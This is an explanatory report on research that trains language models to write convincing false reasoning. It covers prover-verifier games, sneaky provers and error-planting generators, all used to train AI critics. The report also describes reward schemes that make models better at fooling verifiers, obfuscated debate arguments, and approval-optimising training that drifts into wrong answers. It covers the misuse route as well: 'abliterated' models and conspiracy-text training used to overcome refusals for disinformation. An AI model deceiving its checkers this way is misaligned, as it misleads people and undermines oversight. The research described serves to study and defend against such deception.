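# AI trained to produce convincing false reasoning: the risk of misuse and the case for automated critics of online misinformation

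## Why would anyone train an AI to reason falsely?

A false-reasoning model is a language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) that researchers have trained to write arguments that look sound but are wrong. They do this mostly to give people and other AIs practice at finding mistakes, because they learn very little from crude ones. But someone who wants to mislead the public, for example about a vaccine, could use the same arguments or the same model.

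Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the person who spreads it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive. If a seller makes up a cancer cure and an aunt passes the claim on because she believes it, both spread misinformation, but only the seller spreads disinformation. They may use the same words, so a machine given only the text can at best detect that the claim is false, not whether anyone meant to deceive.

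A verifier is a model that scores how likely an argument or answer is to be correct, and a critic is a model that states in words what is wrong with it. Given a bad proof, a verifier might return a score of 0.1, while a critic would write that the fourth line divides by zero. To train either one, or to tell how well it works, researchers need ground truth, meaning a trusted record of which answers are correct. For a critic, the record must also show what is wrong with each incorrect answer, because a critic can reject a bad proof for a bad reason. Researchers can create such a record with planted errors, which are mistakes put into a text on purpose so that the experimenter knows where they are and what kind they are.

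### A bad proof that 2 + 2 = 4

*Proposal on AI evaluation*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, calls the idea "false-proving" and gives an example. The author worries about powerful AI systems that draw up plans for people. Such a system could be asked to prove that its plan works, but the proof might contain a false step. People are poor at finding false steps because their teachers showed them correct proofs and hardly ever false ones, so they learn to assume that whatever looks logical is true. The author therefore suggests short exercises with bad proofs, some of which have true conclusions.

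The example is an attempted proof that 2 + 2 = 4. It begins with a lemma, or helping result, that any two natural numbers a and b are equal. The argument for the lemma uses induction on the larger of the two numbers, which means proving the smallest case and then showing that each case follows from the one before.

1. If the larger number is 1, both numbers are 1, so they are equal.
2. If the larger number is more than 1, subtract one from each. The new pair belongs to the previous case, so a − 1 = b − 1, and therefore a = b.
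3. Now 3 + 1 = 4, because 4 is the number after 3. By the lemma, 3 = 2 and 1 = 2. Substitute, and 2 + 2 = 4.

Step 1 is valid because the natural numbers here start at 1. Step 2 fails for some pairs. It can reduce 5 and 7 to 4 and 6, which are still natural numbers, but it reduces 1 and 2 to 0 and 1, and the previous case doesn't cover 0 because this proof doesn't count it as a natural number. Every unequal pair eventually reduces to a pair that includes 0. For example, the proof derives 3 = 2 from 2 = 1, and 2 = 1 from 1 = 0, which it never shows. Counting 0 as a natural number doesn't fix this, because step 1 would then have to show that 0 and 1 are equal, which is false.

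The teaching device is much older than language models. The mathematician George Pólya set a close variant of this lemma as an exercise in a 1954 book, and it would be hard to say who invented the device first.

Because 2 + 2 does equal 4, a grader who compared only the last line of this proof with an answer key would pass it. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on AI tools for economic theory, reviews evidence that graders do give language models credit for right answers with invalid working. When models make mistakes in mathematics, the mistakes tend to be fluent and plausible. The same review cites a 2025 test called BrokenMath, by Petrov and colleagues, in which the strongest model tested still produced a confident "proof" of a false theorem about 29% of the time. Models therefore already produce some false reasoning without special training, but its flaws are unlabeled. Somebody has to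 do the hard work of finding an accidental flaw before anyone can teach with it.

A commenter under the LessWrong post asked whether the false proofs were for training people or AIs. The answer was both, since an AI might honestly not understand where its own logic goes wrong. The same reply included a concern that people who tell deliberate falsehoods to a very capable AI may struggle to explain to it why lies are sometimes justifiable.

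### Readers, critics and overseers

The essayist Gwern worked out a version for human readers in *Fake Journal Club*. Most researchers learn to doubt what they read slowly, by watching others do it in journal clubs, where people meet to critique a paper, or in similar settings. Gwern wanted something closer to calibration training, in which people answer a few hundred trivia questions, give a probability for each answer, and learn within an hour how confident they should be. Whole papers are too long for this, because an hour spent deciding whether a paper is fake yields only one yes-or-no answer, which the reader may get right by spotting a typesetting mistake. A professor described in the essay "My Favorite Liar" put one deliberate error in every lecture, which is closer to what Gwern wanted, but inventing the errors still takes a lot of work.

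Gwern's solution was to hand the forging to a language model, at the time GPT-3. The reader goes through a paper paragraph by paragraph and each time picks the real continuation from among about four. The paper itself can be invented, say a study of unicorns in the Andes, so that nobody wins by having read it before. Ideally readers choose each option equally often, and the site drops any fake that too few people fall for and generates a new one. That rule makes for a good quiz. It also means that the site would gradually build up a collection of the false scientific passages that fool people best. (Gwern describes a design and reports no trial of it.)

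An AI critic needs far more of the same kind of exercise. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collects solutions with annotated errors for research on how people can supervise AI on problems too hard for them to check alone. It is intended for several methods, including critics; debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a judge; and the prover-verifier game, in which a prover tries to convince a verifier that learns to accept only correct work. Experimenters need a record of the actual error to tell whether a critic found it or merely complained. People can plant only so many errors by hand, but a false-reasoning model can keep producing new ones after the critic has learned the old ones.

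Another reason is to test whether an AI could fool the people who supervise it. In *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022), Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, proposed training a "persuader" AI to convince people of statements, some true and some false, for which the experimenters know the truth. The persuader would be allowed to manipulate people if that works. An "analyser" AI would then go through the conversations and describe the tricks in terms that people can follow, and narrow "detector" AIs would learn to recognise them. The persuader would try again on people who now have a detector to help them, and the rounds would continue until it finds no new tricks. Only the detectors would be released, while the persuader would stay in a secure test setting. Each new generation of AI would go through the same procedure.

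Manipulation is broader than false reasoning because it includes threats and appeals to emotion. But Davidson extends the plan to a "deceiver" AI that tries to win a human's approval for bad work, which is close to the false-reasoning model. The exercise is also a risk assessment. If people using detectors still fall for the persuader, that is worth knowing before anyone deploys a comparable system.

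Davidson also hopes that the process would steer AIs toward techniques that work much better for truths than for falsehoods, which he calls asymmetric. He gives deductive reasoning as an example. The fake proof that 2 + 2 = 4 suggests how hard this could be, because it has the form of a deduction throughout, so a detector that rewarded that form would reward it too.

Davidson acknowledged many drawbacks to the method. It would not scale to superintelligent AI, and it works less well on tricks that people can't understand. It can't catch an AI that undermines a group by never mentioning anything good about it. It could also do harm if the techniques leaked before the defences existed. Davidson thought the benefits might be fairly large or slight, and wanted experiments to find out which.

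### Is a flaw easier to find than correct work is to produce?

These schemes all depend on the hypothesis that finding a flaw is easier than producing correct work. If it holds, a weaker critic, or a person with a critic's help, can supervise an AI that is better at the job than either of them. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They noted an exception for yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer can be as hard as giving it unless the answer comes with an explanation. In a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gave the example of a large codebase, where a person will struggle to find a subtle bug but can much more easily confirm one that a model has pointed out.

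Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) based the method in *AI safety via debate* on the claim that, in a debate, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They added that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question. Their claim differs from the similar-sounding one by Leike and his colleagues because it compares the checker with a liar, who does not have to produce correct work, rather than with an honest worker.

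For misinformation, the critic's work has to be compared with the liar's, and the critic's looks harder. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei places tasks on a scale by how hard they are to check compared with how hard they are to do. Sudoku is at one end because it is slow to solve and trivial to check, while adding two 900-digit numbers is about as much work either way. Fact-checking an essay is at the other end because it may take longer than writing one. Wei cites Brandolini's law, the saying that refuting nonsense takes ten times the energy of producing it. This is a problem for a general critic, one meant to work on any claim found online. Wei also observes that preparation can shift the balance, since anyone with the answer key can mark a competition problem in a second. A laboratory with ground truth has such a key, but people reading the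 news mostly don't.

Part of the intuition that checking is easier than finding comes from computer science, where many puzzles have solutions that are quick to check and, as far as anyone knows, slow to find. But theorists picked out that class of puzzles because checking is quick. In other cases, checking can be harder. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide, for every program, whether it stops. A customer who commissions a program can send back an unreadable one and ask for a plainer version, but someone reading a social media post can't do the same.

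The measurements are mixed. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems step by step, and human annotators determined which steps were correct. Each model's share of correct verdicts was consistently higher than its share of correct steps. A model that approved every step would have had equal shares, so the higher share of correct verdicts means that each model rejected more incorrect steps than correct ones.

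Something similar holds for plain facts. Tim Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, and it was right half the time. When shown a score and asked whether it was correct, it accepted 80% of the true scores and rejected 88% of the false ones. False answers were harder to reject when they were close to the truth. In questions about the weekly music charts, models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same rank in a neighbouring week than a random song from the top ten. And when the researchers taught smaller models that a fact had changed, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. A competent liar would therefore use near misses and outdated facts.

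The best-known result on the other side comes from *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which collected 324 subtly wrong programs from programming contests and asked models for an input that would make each one fail. OpenAI's o3-mini, whose contest rating implied that it could solve up to 48% of the problems from scratch, found such an input for fewer than 9% of the programs. Models have improved enormously since, so the 9% figure is out of date. The test also favoured hard cases by design, because it gave priority to mistakes that the contest organisers' own tests had missed. Still, the gap between the two numbers makes it hard to keep assuming that refuting a solution is easier than producing one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes "verifying is easier" as a working premise of current AI training, and discusses a study in which models were better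 at writing software tests than at judging which ones were right.

*QED* (2026) describes a system for proving open problems in mathematics that at first used the same model to write proofs and, in separate sessions, to check them. The checker often missed subtle flaws, and the paper attributes this to the prover and checker sharing the same habits of reasoning. A laboratory that builds its critic and its false-reasoning model from the same base model might have the same problem.

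Results with human judges are also mixed. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that debate helped judges, but it cites earlier experiments in which one or two rounds of debate did not significantly improve their accuracy. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes one way a dishonest debater can win, the obfuscated argument, which hides the false step so well that the opponent can only guess where it is and has nothing to show the judge. Most of the mistakes in the tests above arose by accident or by swapping one answer for another. A false-reasoning model, by contrast, is rewarded for mistakes that the checker misses, so its training pushes it toward obfuscated arguments.

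## How is such a model trained, and what does the training produce?

The easiest way to get false reasoning out of a model is to ask for it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gave Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 very hard science questions from the GPQA Diamond set, along with the right answers, and told it to pick a plausible wrong answer and defend it to a smaller model, Haiku 4.5. Haiku, which was not warned that it might be lied to, accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1%). In another 198 runs, Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence. Haiku then accepted 18 wrong answers (9.1%), but the difference could easily be chance.

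Sonnet had not been trained to produce convincing false reasoning, but a model can be trained to do so through a repeated prover-verifier game. In each round, the prover earns a reward for false arguments that the verifier accepts, and the verifier then trains on those arguments. Most of the evidence on how this training affects a language model comes from one 2024 OpenAI paper, but the game itself is a few years older.

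### The original game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets a weak but trusted verifier against a stronger, untrusted prover. The verifier's goal is to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, while the prover's is to make the verifier answer "yes" whatever the truth is. Their goals therefore align when the right answer is yes and conflict when it is no.

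In one of the test tasks, the verifier had to determine whether a plus sign hidden in a small image of red and blue squares was blue. The verifier could process only part of the image, so it relied on the prover to send it a position to check. After training, the prover sent the position of the blue plus if there was one. Otherwise, it sent the position of the patch that most resembled a blue plus, and the verifier checked that patch and answered no.

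The researchers then froze the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it. Every "yes" from the verifier was still right. When they did the same with a verifier that had trained with a fully cooperative prover, every "yes" was wrong. That verifier had never needed to check anything, so it had not learned to. The task is tiny, but the comparison is a good argument for including a deceptive prover in training.

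Anil and colleagues also worked out when such a game leads to honest checking, by comparing eight versions that differ in who commits to a strategy first and when the players see the problem. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information, because the verifier would use any pattern in them to pick out the false cases. They call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the disinformation tactic of putting out so much rubbish that people can't tell what is true. If both commit at once, they can get stuck with the verifier ignoring the prover. The game reliably leads to honest checking when the verifier commits first, before it sees the problem, and the prover has to meet the verifier's standard of proof.

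### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the game to OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models and grade-school math problems. They were not trying to build a liar. When they trained a model only to get the right answers, its solutions grew longer and eventually became unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. The researchers wanted solutions that a weaker checker could follow, and they defined this with two properties from the theory of interactive proofs:

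- **Completeness:** for every problem, the helpful prover writes a correct solution and the verifier gives it the top score of 1.
- **Soundness:** the verifier gives a score of 0 to every incorrect solution, from any prover of the same model family.

A verifier must be sound and also accept correct solutions, because it could meet the first requirement by rejecting everything, which would make it useless, or the second by accepting everything. Soundness in this sense is also limited to one model family, so it doesn't protect against a liar that is more capable than the helpful prover.

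"Correct" also has a narrow meaning here, because a program checks only the final answer. A sneaky prover that wrote a false proof that 2 + 2 = 4 would fail, because its answer is correct. The game therefore produces false reasoning only for false conclusions.

The paper's theorem states that, with the verifier as leader, the players are at a Stackelberg equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness hold. In such an equilibrium, the leader chooses its strategy knowing that the other player will respond as well as it can, and neither can gain by changing its strategy. The reasoning is that if the verifier gave any wrong solution a score above 0, the sneaky prover could gain by switching to that solution, and the verifier would then be making an error that a better verifier would avoid.

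The theorem assumes that the prover can be any fixed rule that assigns a solution to each problem, but language models choose their words partly at random and can represent only some of those rules. This matters because a real sneaky prover tries only the arguments that its training happens to reach, not every possible text, so a verifier can withstand it and still be fooled by many other arguments. The proof also assumes that a verifier that makes no mistakes is available, which is in doubt for a small model. And as Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge, nothing guarantees that training will find the equilibrium.

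Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, use a more forgiving definition, in which the verifier may wrongly reject or wrongly accept as long as the probabilities of the two errors add up to less than 1, so that it is always more likely to accept a true case than a false one. They show that the link Anil and colleagues found between equilibrium and valid proofs depends on restrictions on the players' strategies. Without those restrictions, reaching the equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system for some problems. The theory is a reason to design the game in a certain way, but only experiments can show whether training produces a good verifier.

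### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues started with a public set of grade-school problems, added 100,000 that ChatGPT had generated, and divided the training problems into two halves, one for the prover and one for the verifier. At the start of each round, both models go back to their original state. Only the verifier's training data changes from round to round. A round in the main experiment goes as follows:

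1. The researchers collect solutions from the original prover and, after the first round, from the provers of earlier rounds as well. They balance the mix so that half the solutions are correct.
2. The verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
3. The prover, a single network, receives problems with a prompt that makes it either helpful or sneaky, with equal probability. It learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it writes solutions, gets a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that earned more.
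4. The round ends when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score as high with the verifier as the helpful prover's correct ones. The new solutions go into the mix for the next round.

The verifier is trained on pairs of solutions, one correct and one incorrect, and gives each solution a score V. The probability that it ranks a pair correctly is σ(V(correct) − V(incorrect)), where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 points for the correct solution gives about 0.88. Training increases this probability, while a small penalty on large scores keeps them centred near zero.

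The prompt for the sneaky role announces a dishonest mode but then presents the request as a study aid. It asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer and warns of negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious. The prompt only starts the behaviour, and training with the reward then develops it.

The reward that worked best is called signed relative convincingness. For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions and the verifier scores them. Subtracting the batch's mean score from each score gives V′, which measures how convincing a solution is compared with the others. The rule is then:

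- If V′ is above 0 and the solution fits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky), the reward is V′.
- If V′ is above 0 and the solution doesn't fit the role, the reward is −V′.
- If V′ is 0 or below, the reward is −1.

Suppose a prover writes four solutions to a problem, and a verifier scores them 3, 2, 0 and −1. Only the second solution is correct. The mean score is 1.

| Solution | Final answer | Score | V′ | Reward if sneaky | Reward if helpful |
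|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | 3 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| B | right | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| C | wrong | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| D | wrong | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

In the sneaky role, only solution A receives a positive reward. Solutions C and D are wrong, as the role requires, but each loses a point because it convinces the verifier less than the average solution does. Training therefore rewards the sneaky prover only for wrong answers that are also persuasive, so it would be misleading to describe it simply as a model trained to be wrong.

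Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that prioritizes the role, which gives the verifier's raw score to any solution that fits the role and −2 to any that doesn't. The sneaky batch above would receive 3, −2, 0 and −1. The results were worse. The sneaky prover quickly learned to write wrong solutions but was slow to make them convincing, and the verifier didn't steadily get harder to fool.

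The researchers suspect that the helpful and sneaky roles soon developed different styles under the role-first reward. A verifier can then do well by recognising the style of each role, without checking the math. To test this, they trained a very small classifier to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. Under the role-first reward, it could do so easily throughout training. Under signed relative convincingness, it was almost perfect by the end of the first round but no better than chance in the last, when style no longer distinguished the two roles. The same problem can arise in any training of this kind. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025), in which a prover faces both helpful and misleading critics, gives the two kinds of critic identical prompts to keep their styles alike.

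### The verifier, the helpful prover and the sneaky prover

Training produces a helpful prover, a sneaky prover, and a verifier that has seen many attempts to fool it. The two provers are the same network with different prompts, so anyone who has the helpful one also has the sneaky one and could misuse it. The helpful prover's accuracy fell toward the end of each round, and Kirchner and colleagues think the shared network could be the reason.

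The sneaky prover's early solutions would not fool a person. In one problem, Alex makes 120 glasses of lemonade and sells 60% of them, and the task is to find how many are left, which is 48. The verifier gave a high score to a sneaky solution from an early round that discusses the meaning of the word "lemonade" and whether fate made Alex sell it, then gives the answer as 40%.

In a later example, two roommates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The sneaky solution correctly adds up the areas, rounds up to whole gallons, and splits the cost, but it states that 1,150 / 400 is 3.25 instead of 2.875. The roommates therefore buy four gallons when three would do, and each pays $100 instead of $75. Someone reading quickly could easily miss the division error. Some solutions from the later rounds are less convincing, such as one from the same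 round that says November has 11 days.

To measure the change, the researchers had GPT-4 rate small portions of the sneaky solutions. The average rating rose from round to round, while the rating of the worst portion stayed very low, which means the solutions became mostly sound, with the error confined to one place. Such solutions are good material for training critics, as Kirchner and colleagues suggest.

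It is less certain that the sneaky prover also became better at fooling people. In the main human test, 75 paid judges made almost 16,000 judgments, with 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. As training went on, they judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. But the incorrect solutions in that test were unintended mistakes by the helpful prover and the comparison models. Sneaky solutions appeared only in an earlier pilot, in which 10 judges had one minute per solution. Their accuracy was fairly high at first and declined over the rounds.

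The researchers call the pilot potentially flawed. The judges saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Practice would have made them better at the later rounds, so it can't explain the decline, but fatigue could. The abstract presents the decline next to the main test's result without this caveat. The pilot is suggestive and consistent with GPT-4's ratings, but results from ten judges who may have been tired are not much evidence that a model trained to fool a small verifier also learns to fool humans.

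### How hard is the verifier to fool?

The success of the training depended heavily on the verifier's size, which Kirchner and colleagues measured by the computing power used in a model's initial training. The game worked well when the verifier was between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size. With a verifier one ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the prover degenerated. When given a problem asking for the age of someone's father, it repeatedly wrote that it would introduce useful notation and then answered "385 dollars"; the correct answer was 45. Such a verifier may be too weak to check anything, so the prover learns to produce whatever nonsense the verifier happens to score highly.

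When the verifier was as large as the prover, training failed in another way. The verifier didn't become harder to fool over the rounds, and the prover solved problems well but wrote solutions that were hard to read. The suggested explanation is that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. QED's checker had similar trouble with proofs from its own base model. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have fixed both failures.

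The researchers also attacked each finished verifier by training new provers only in the sneaky role and counting the training steps until an attacker found an exploit. In the two attacks that used a sneaky reward, an exploit counted as found when 95% of the attacker's answers were wrong and its wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The number of steps generally rose with each round. After the initial round, no attacker succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size, but verifiers a thousandth of its size remained exploitable until round 4.

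These figures describe the resources needed for only the attacks that the researchers tried. Someone with more computing power could train for longer than 8,000 steps, and someone with access to the verifier's internals could use methods that the paper leaves to future work. Attacks on deployed checkers raise further problems, which this report discusses later.

### Rewarding persuasion alone

In another variant, the prover is given no role, and its reward is the verifier's score. The paper calls this iterative Goodharting, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. At first the prover's accuracy holds up or improves, because correct solutions tend to score well. Eventually the prover finds wrong solutions that score even better, and its accuracy collapses. The researchers stopped each round when accuracy fell below 20%, added the prover's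 solutions to the verifier's training data, and started a new round.

This prover was rewarded for convincing an imperfect judge and was never asked for a false statement. It still ended up wrong most of the time, because being wrong was an easier way to convince the judge. Chatbot training often uses a reward of the same form, with a model of human approval as the judge, which is why Kirchner and colleagues chose this variant. Training can therefore produce a false-reasoning model even when no one intends it to.

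The verifier benefited somewhat, as the prover generally took longer to find an exploit over the rounds. But verifiers trained this way were not always more robust against provers with the sneaky rewards. Human judges' accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds, but that result comes from the same flawed pilot.

### Giving the liar the right answer

The helpful prover, trained to write readable solutions, ended up more accurate than the model it started from but less accurate than a model trained only to be correct. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60% and the correctness-only model's at about 80%, and tried to close the gap by dividing the work between two models. The solver learns only to get the right answer. The translator then rewrites the solver's work as a proof that a small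 verifier can check. It must keep the solver's answer in its faithful role and write a convincing proof of a wrong answer in its sneaky role.

The sneaky translator also receives the true answer, which makes it easier to learn to lie. Without it, the model has to solve the problem, at least implicitly, to know which answer to avoid. Kim and Lee found training too slow without this help, even in the ordinary game they ran for comparison.

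On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the full system 56.9%, so the translation barely reduced accuracy. The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases. Kim and Lee's own version of the ordinary game reached only 22.3%. That is a far bigger loss than the drop from 80% to 60%, but it probably overstates the weakness of the original method, because Kim and Lee used much smaller models (Llama 2 for the prover), changed several details and, as they acknowledge, gave their prover no room to think before it wrote its proof. As in the OpenAI experiments, the sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing false proofs in the second round than in the first.

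The proofs were not tested on human readers, but the paper includes some of them. One problem asks how many books people borrowed from a library in total if they borrowed 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The right answer is 42 + 126 = 168. Before training, the sneaky translator interrupts itself, adds yesterday's books twice to get 210, and ends with a claim that the verifier will surely be convinced. After eight rounds of training, it correctly calculates that 126 books were borrowed today but gives that as the total. This is a good lie because it is a natural mistake, and the untrained solver had made the same one while trying to answer correctly.

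The faithful translator's proof from the eighth round is less reassuring. It also gives 42 books for yesterday and works out 126 for today, then states the answer as 168 without adding the two numbers. Kim and Lee present it as an improvement because it is short and direct. But the true proof and the false one now contain the same two steps and differ only in the last line, so a reader would have to do the missing addition to tell which is right. This is one example and may not be typical, but it shows that a proof can get a high score from a small verifier without being easier to check.

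### Spoiling one step at a time

Other researchers have trained models to plant an error in a single step of a solution, which gives a critic more precise practice. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a "sneaky generator" that takes a correct step in a math solution, chooses one of five common types of error, and rewrites the step to contain it. A critic then judges the step, and the winner gets a reward of 1 while the loser gets −1.

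Final answers alone can't show whether a step is wrong, so Chen and colleagues had a model finish the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. They counted the altered step as a real error if the model reached the right answer at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. The generator needed a reward for derailing the solution. Without it, its success rate at doing so fell from 21.5% before any game was played to 12.1%.

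Over two rounds, the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a test with human-labelled steps, rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. The generator improved too. The share of its real errors that the original critic missed rose from 20.6% to 32.5% after the first round, then fell to 30.3% after the second.

The generator and critic also have to be fairly evenly matched. After the first round, the generator fooled the improved critic only 13.2% of the time. When the researchers trained the critic further on those lopsided games, its accuracy fell from 76.8% to 72.0%. They fixed this by pairing the stronger generator with the older, weaker critic. A critic that wins nearly every time seems to learn little and may even get worse, so a laboratory that wants a better critic has an ongoing reason to build a more deceptive generator.

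*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses a similar game with a verifier that scores each step. The generator earns 1 for a wrong step that the verifier accepts, 0 for a wrong step that it catches, and −1 if the step is still correct. On a dice problem, the generator at first miscounted the odd faces of a die. Midway through training, it misread the problem's rules in a way that looked consistent. Later, it took a plain average of probabilities where the problem called for a weighted one, the kind of mistake a decent student makes.

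When other models used the finished verifier to choose their steps, they solved more problems than with the best competing verifier. Juneja and colleagues report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points, but a simple average of their published scores on the five math tests gives a gain of about 2.3. The verifier also caught an error in a solution that divided by zero but still reached the right answer, which a check of the final answer would have missed. A larger generator improved the results more than a larger verifier did.

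In the errors that this verifier still missed, the solver applied a real theorem where its conditions don't hold. The verifier accepted one solution that applied a test for alternating series to a series that doesn't alternate, and another that used an inequality outside the range where it holds. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator, a model with 8 billion parameters, was not good enough to invent errors of this type, so the verifier never had to learn to catch them.

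## Could the model be turned to disinformation?

Someone who wanted to use this research for disinformation could take the trained model, copy the method used to train it, or reuse the false arguments as training data. Taking the model would probably help a propagandist the least, even though anyone with its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could prompt it to act as the sneaky prover.

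### The model, the method and the data

The sneaky prover's later mistakes can be hard to spot, like the division error in the painting problem, but they wouldn't help someone who wants to frighten parents about a vaccine. A false medical claim often depends on a fact that readers can't check, or on a real study that doesn't support it. The sneaky prover wasn't trained on either, because each math problem contained all the facts it needed. Kirchner and colleagues used only one dataset and did not study whether the results carry over to other subjects. They expect that training on many subjects with known answers could help models write clear solutions in subjects without them. The same could be true of misleading solutions, so a sneaky prover trained on medicine, law and statistics would be more worrying than the one from 2024.

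OpenAI has kept the weights of its GPT-4 models private, but others can repeat the training without them. Kim and Lee ran their version of the game on Llama 2, which anyone can download.

Copying the method is a better plan, because a propagandist doesn't need ground truth. Some of the prover's answers can be right, since true statements can also mislead people, a tactic called paltering. The propagandist can therefore drop the correctness label and reward convincingness alone, as Kirchner and colleagues did in one variant. This also allows training on subjects that have no answer key.

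But the training still needs a judge, and the judge should have the same weaknesses as the public, which a small model that checks arithmetic doesn't have. Records of how people responded to real messages would be more useful. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of such records that Singh and colleagues built in 2024. Singh's group started with 180 million promotional tweets and picked out 1.57 million pairs in which the same author had posted two similar messages at about the same time and one got far more likes. They used the pairs to train a small model that outdid GPT-4 in their tests of persuasiveness. Likes show what appeals to people rather than what they believe, but a propagandist would also want to know what appeals to them.

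The third route is to reuse a dataset. The annotated errors that Recchia and colleagues collected are of little use to a propagandist, who could get flawed arguments from any chatbot.

Datasets made to study persuasion are a more realistic concern, because other researchers have already used one to train models to persuade. Anthropic compiled it to measure how persuasive its own models were, and published it in 2024. It contains claims, arguments for them, and ratings of how far readers agreed with each claim before and after reading the argument. *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,294 arguments, 280 of them deliberately deceptive. Chang's group and Dalmiere's each trained a model on the dataset for research, and a propagandist could do the same.

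### What would special training add?

Ordinary models already argue for falsehoods when asked, as Sonnet 4.6 did with the science questions. Some models refuse, but users can download "abliterated" copies of open models, edited to remove most of their tendency to refuse.

Researchers who fight disinformation also use these copies. *Retrieving Climate Change Disinformation by Narrative* (Upravitelev, Solopova et al., 2026) tests a way to find texts that promote a given story, for example that carbon dioxide is harmless because plants need it. Such texts may share hardly any words, so the researchers had a model invent ten examples of the story and searched for real texts that resembled them. They scored the search from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the right texts ranked near the top. On a collection of 2,904 short texts, the search scored 0.299 without invented examples, 0.468 with examples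 from Google's Gemma 3, and 0.494 with examples from an abliterated copy of Gemma 3. The ordinary model's disinformation was therefore nearly as useful for the search, and on a second collection, of oil and gas advertisements, the abliterated copy had no overall advantage.

Dalmiere and colleagues measured how much more persuasive further training makes a model. They began with an abliterated copy of Llama 3.1, a small, 8-billion-parameter model. It still refused when they told it to write more persuasively, so they first trained it on text from conspiracy websites, which overcame the refusals. They then trained it on Anthropic's claims and arguments. Finally, they trained it on pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed readers' ratings much more than the other. This last stage comes close to rewarding the model only for how well it convinces people.

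The researchers then recruited 835 people in the United States and assigned each of them to one source of text. The participants read about ten political questions, such as whether to keep the penny or expand the Supreme Court, and rated their agreement before and after each text. The models tailored their texts to the reader's age, politics and personal values, among other things.

| Source of the text | Average change in agreement |
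|---|---|
| Neutral text, not tailored | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Llama after conspiracy training | 0.103 |
| Llama after persuasion training as well | 0.178 |
| Llama after all three stages | 0.185 |

Persuasion training increased the average change by 73% compared with conspiracy training alone. The difference is modest, at 0.3 standard deviations, but the training was cheap. The study detected no further gain from the final stage. This is only weak evidence that rewarding convincingness doesn't help, because the final stage's training pairs came from the same dataset as the stage before, so the model may have had little left to learn from them.

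The table also includes a doubtful comparison, in which a small, free model seems to become three times as persuasive as GPT-4. GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text, whereas earlier experiments cited in the paper found it quite persuasive. The researchers did not preregister the study (publish their plan in advance). A follow-up analysis puts GPT-4 about 0.13 above the neutral text for people with typical starting views, although the two averages in the table are practically equal, and the paper doesn't explain the conflict. GPT-4 is also an old model now. Because the questions were matters of opinion, the experiment measured persuasion in general and not the ability to defend a falsehood.

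The training probably matters most to someone who avoids the best commercial models for fear of a ban and runs a small one at home instead. The sneaky prover's skill, hiding one error in otherwise sound work, is more specialised. It would help where a careful reader or an automated checker examines a false claim before it reaches the audience, but many social media posts get no such check.

### Do propagandists need better arguments?

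People disagreed about whether language models would be useful for disinformation even before chatbots were widely used. The 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3 listed misinformation among the likely misuses and reported that readers could tell the model's short news articles from human ones only 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing. But it found no sign that language models had changed what organised propaganda groups were doing. Later that year, OpenAI and Stanford University held a workshop on such models. According to a 2021 report on the workshop, some participants thought human writers might remain cheaper for disinformation, while others expected automation to be far cheaper, and they agreed that the economics needed study.

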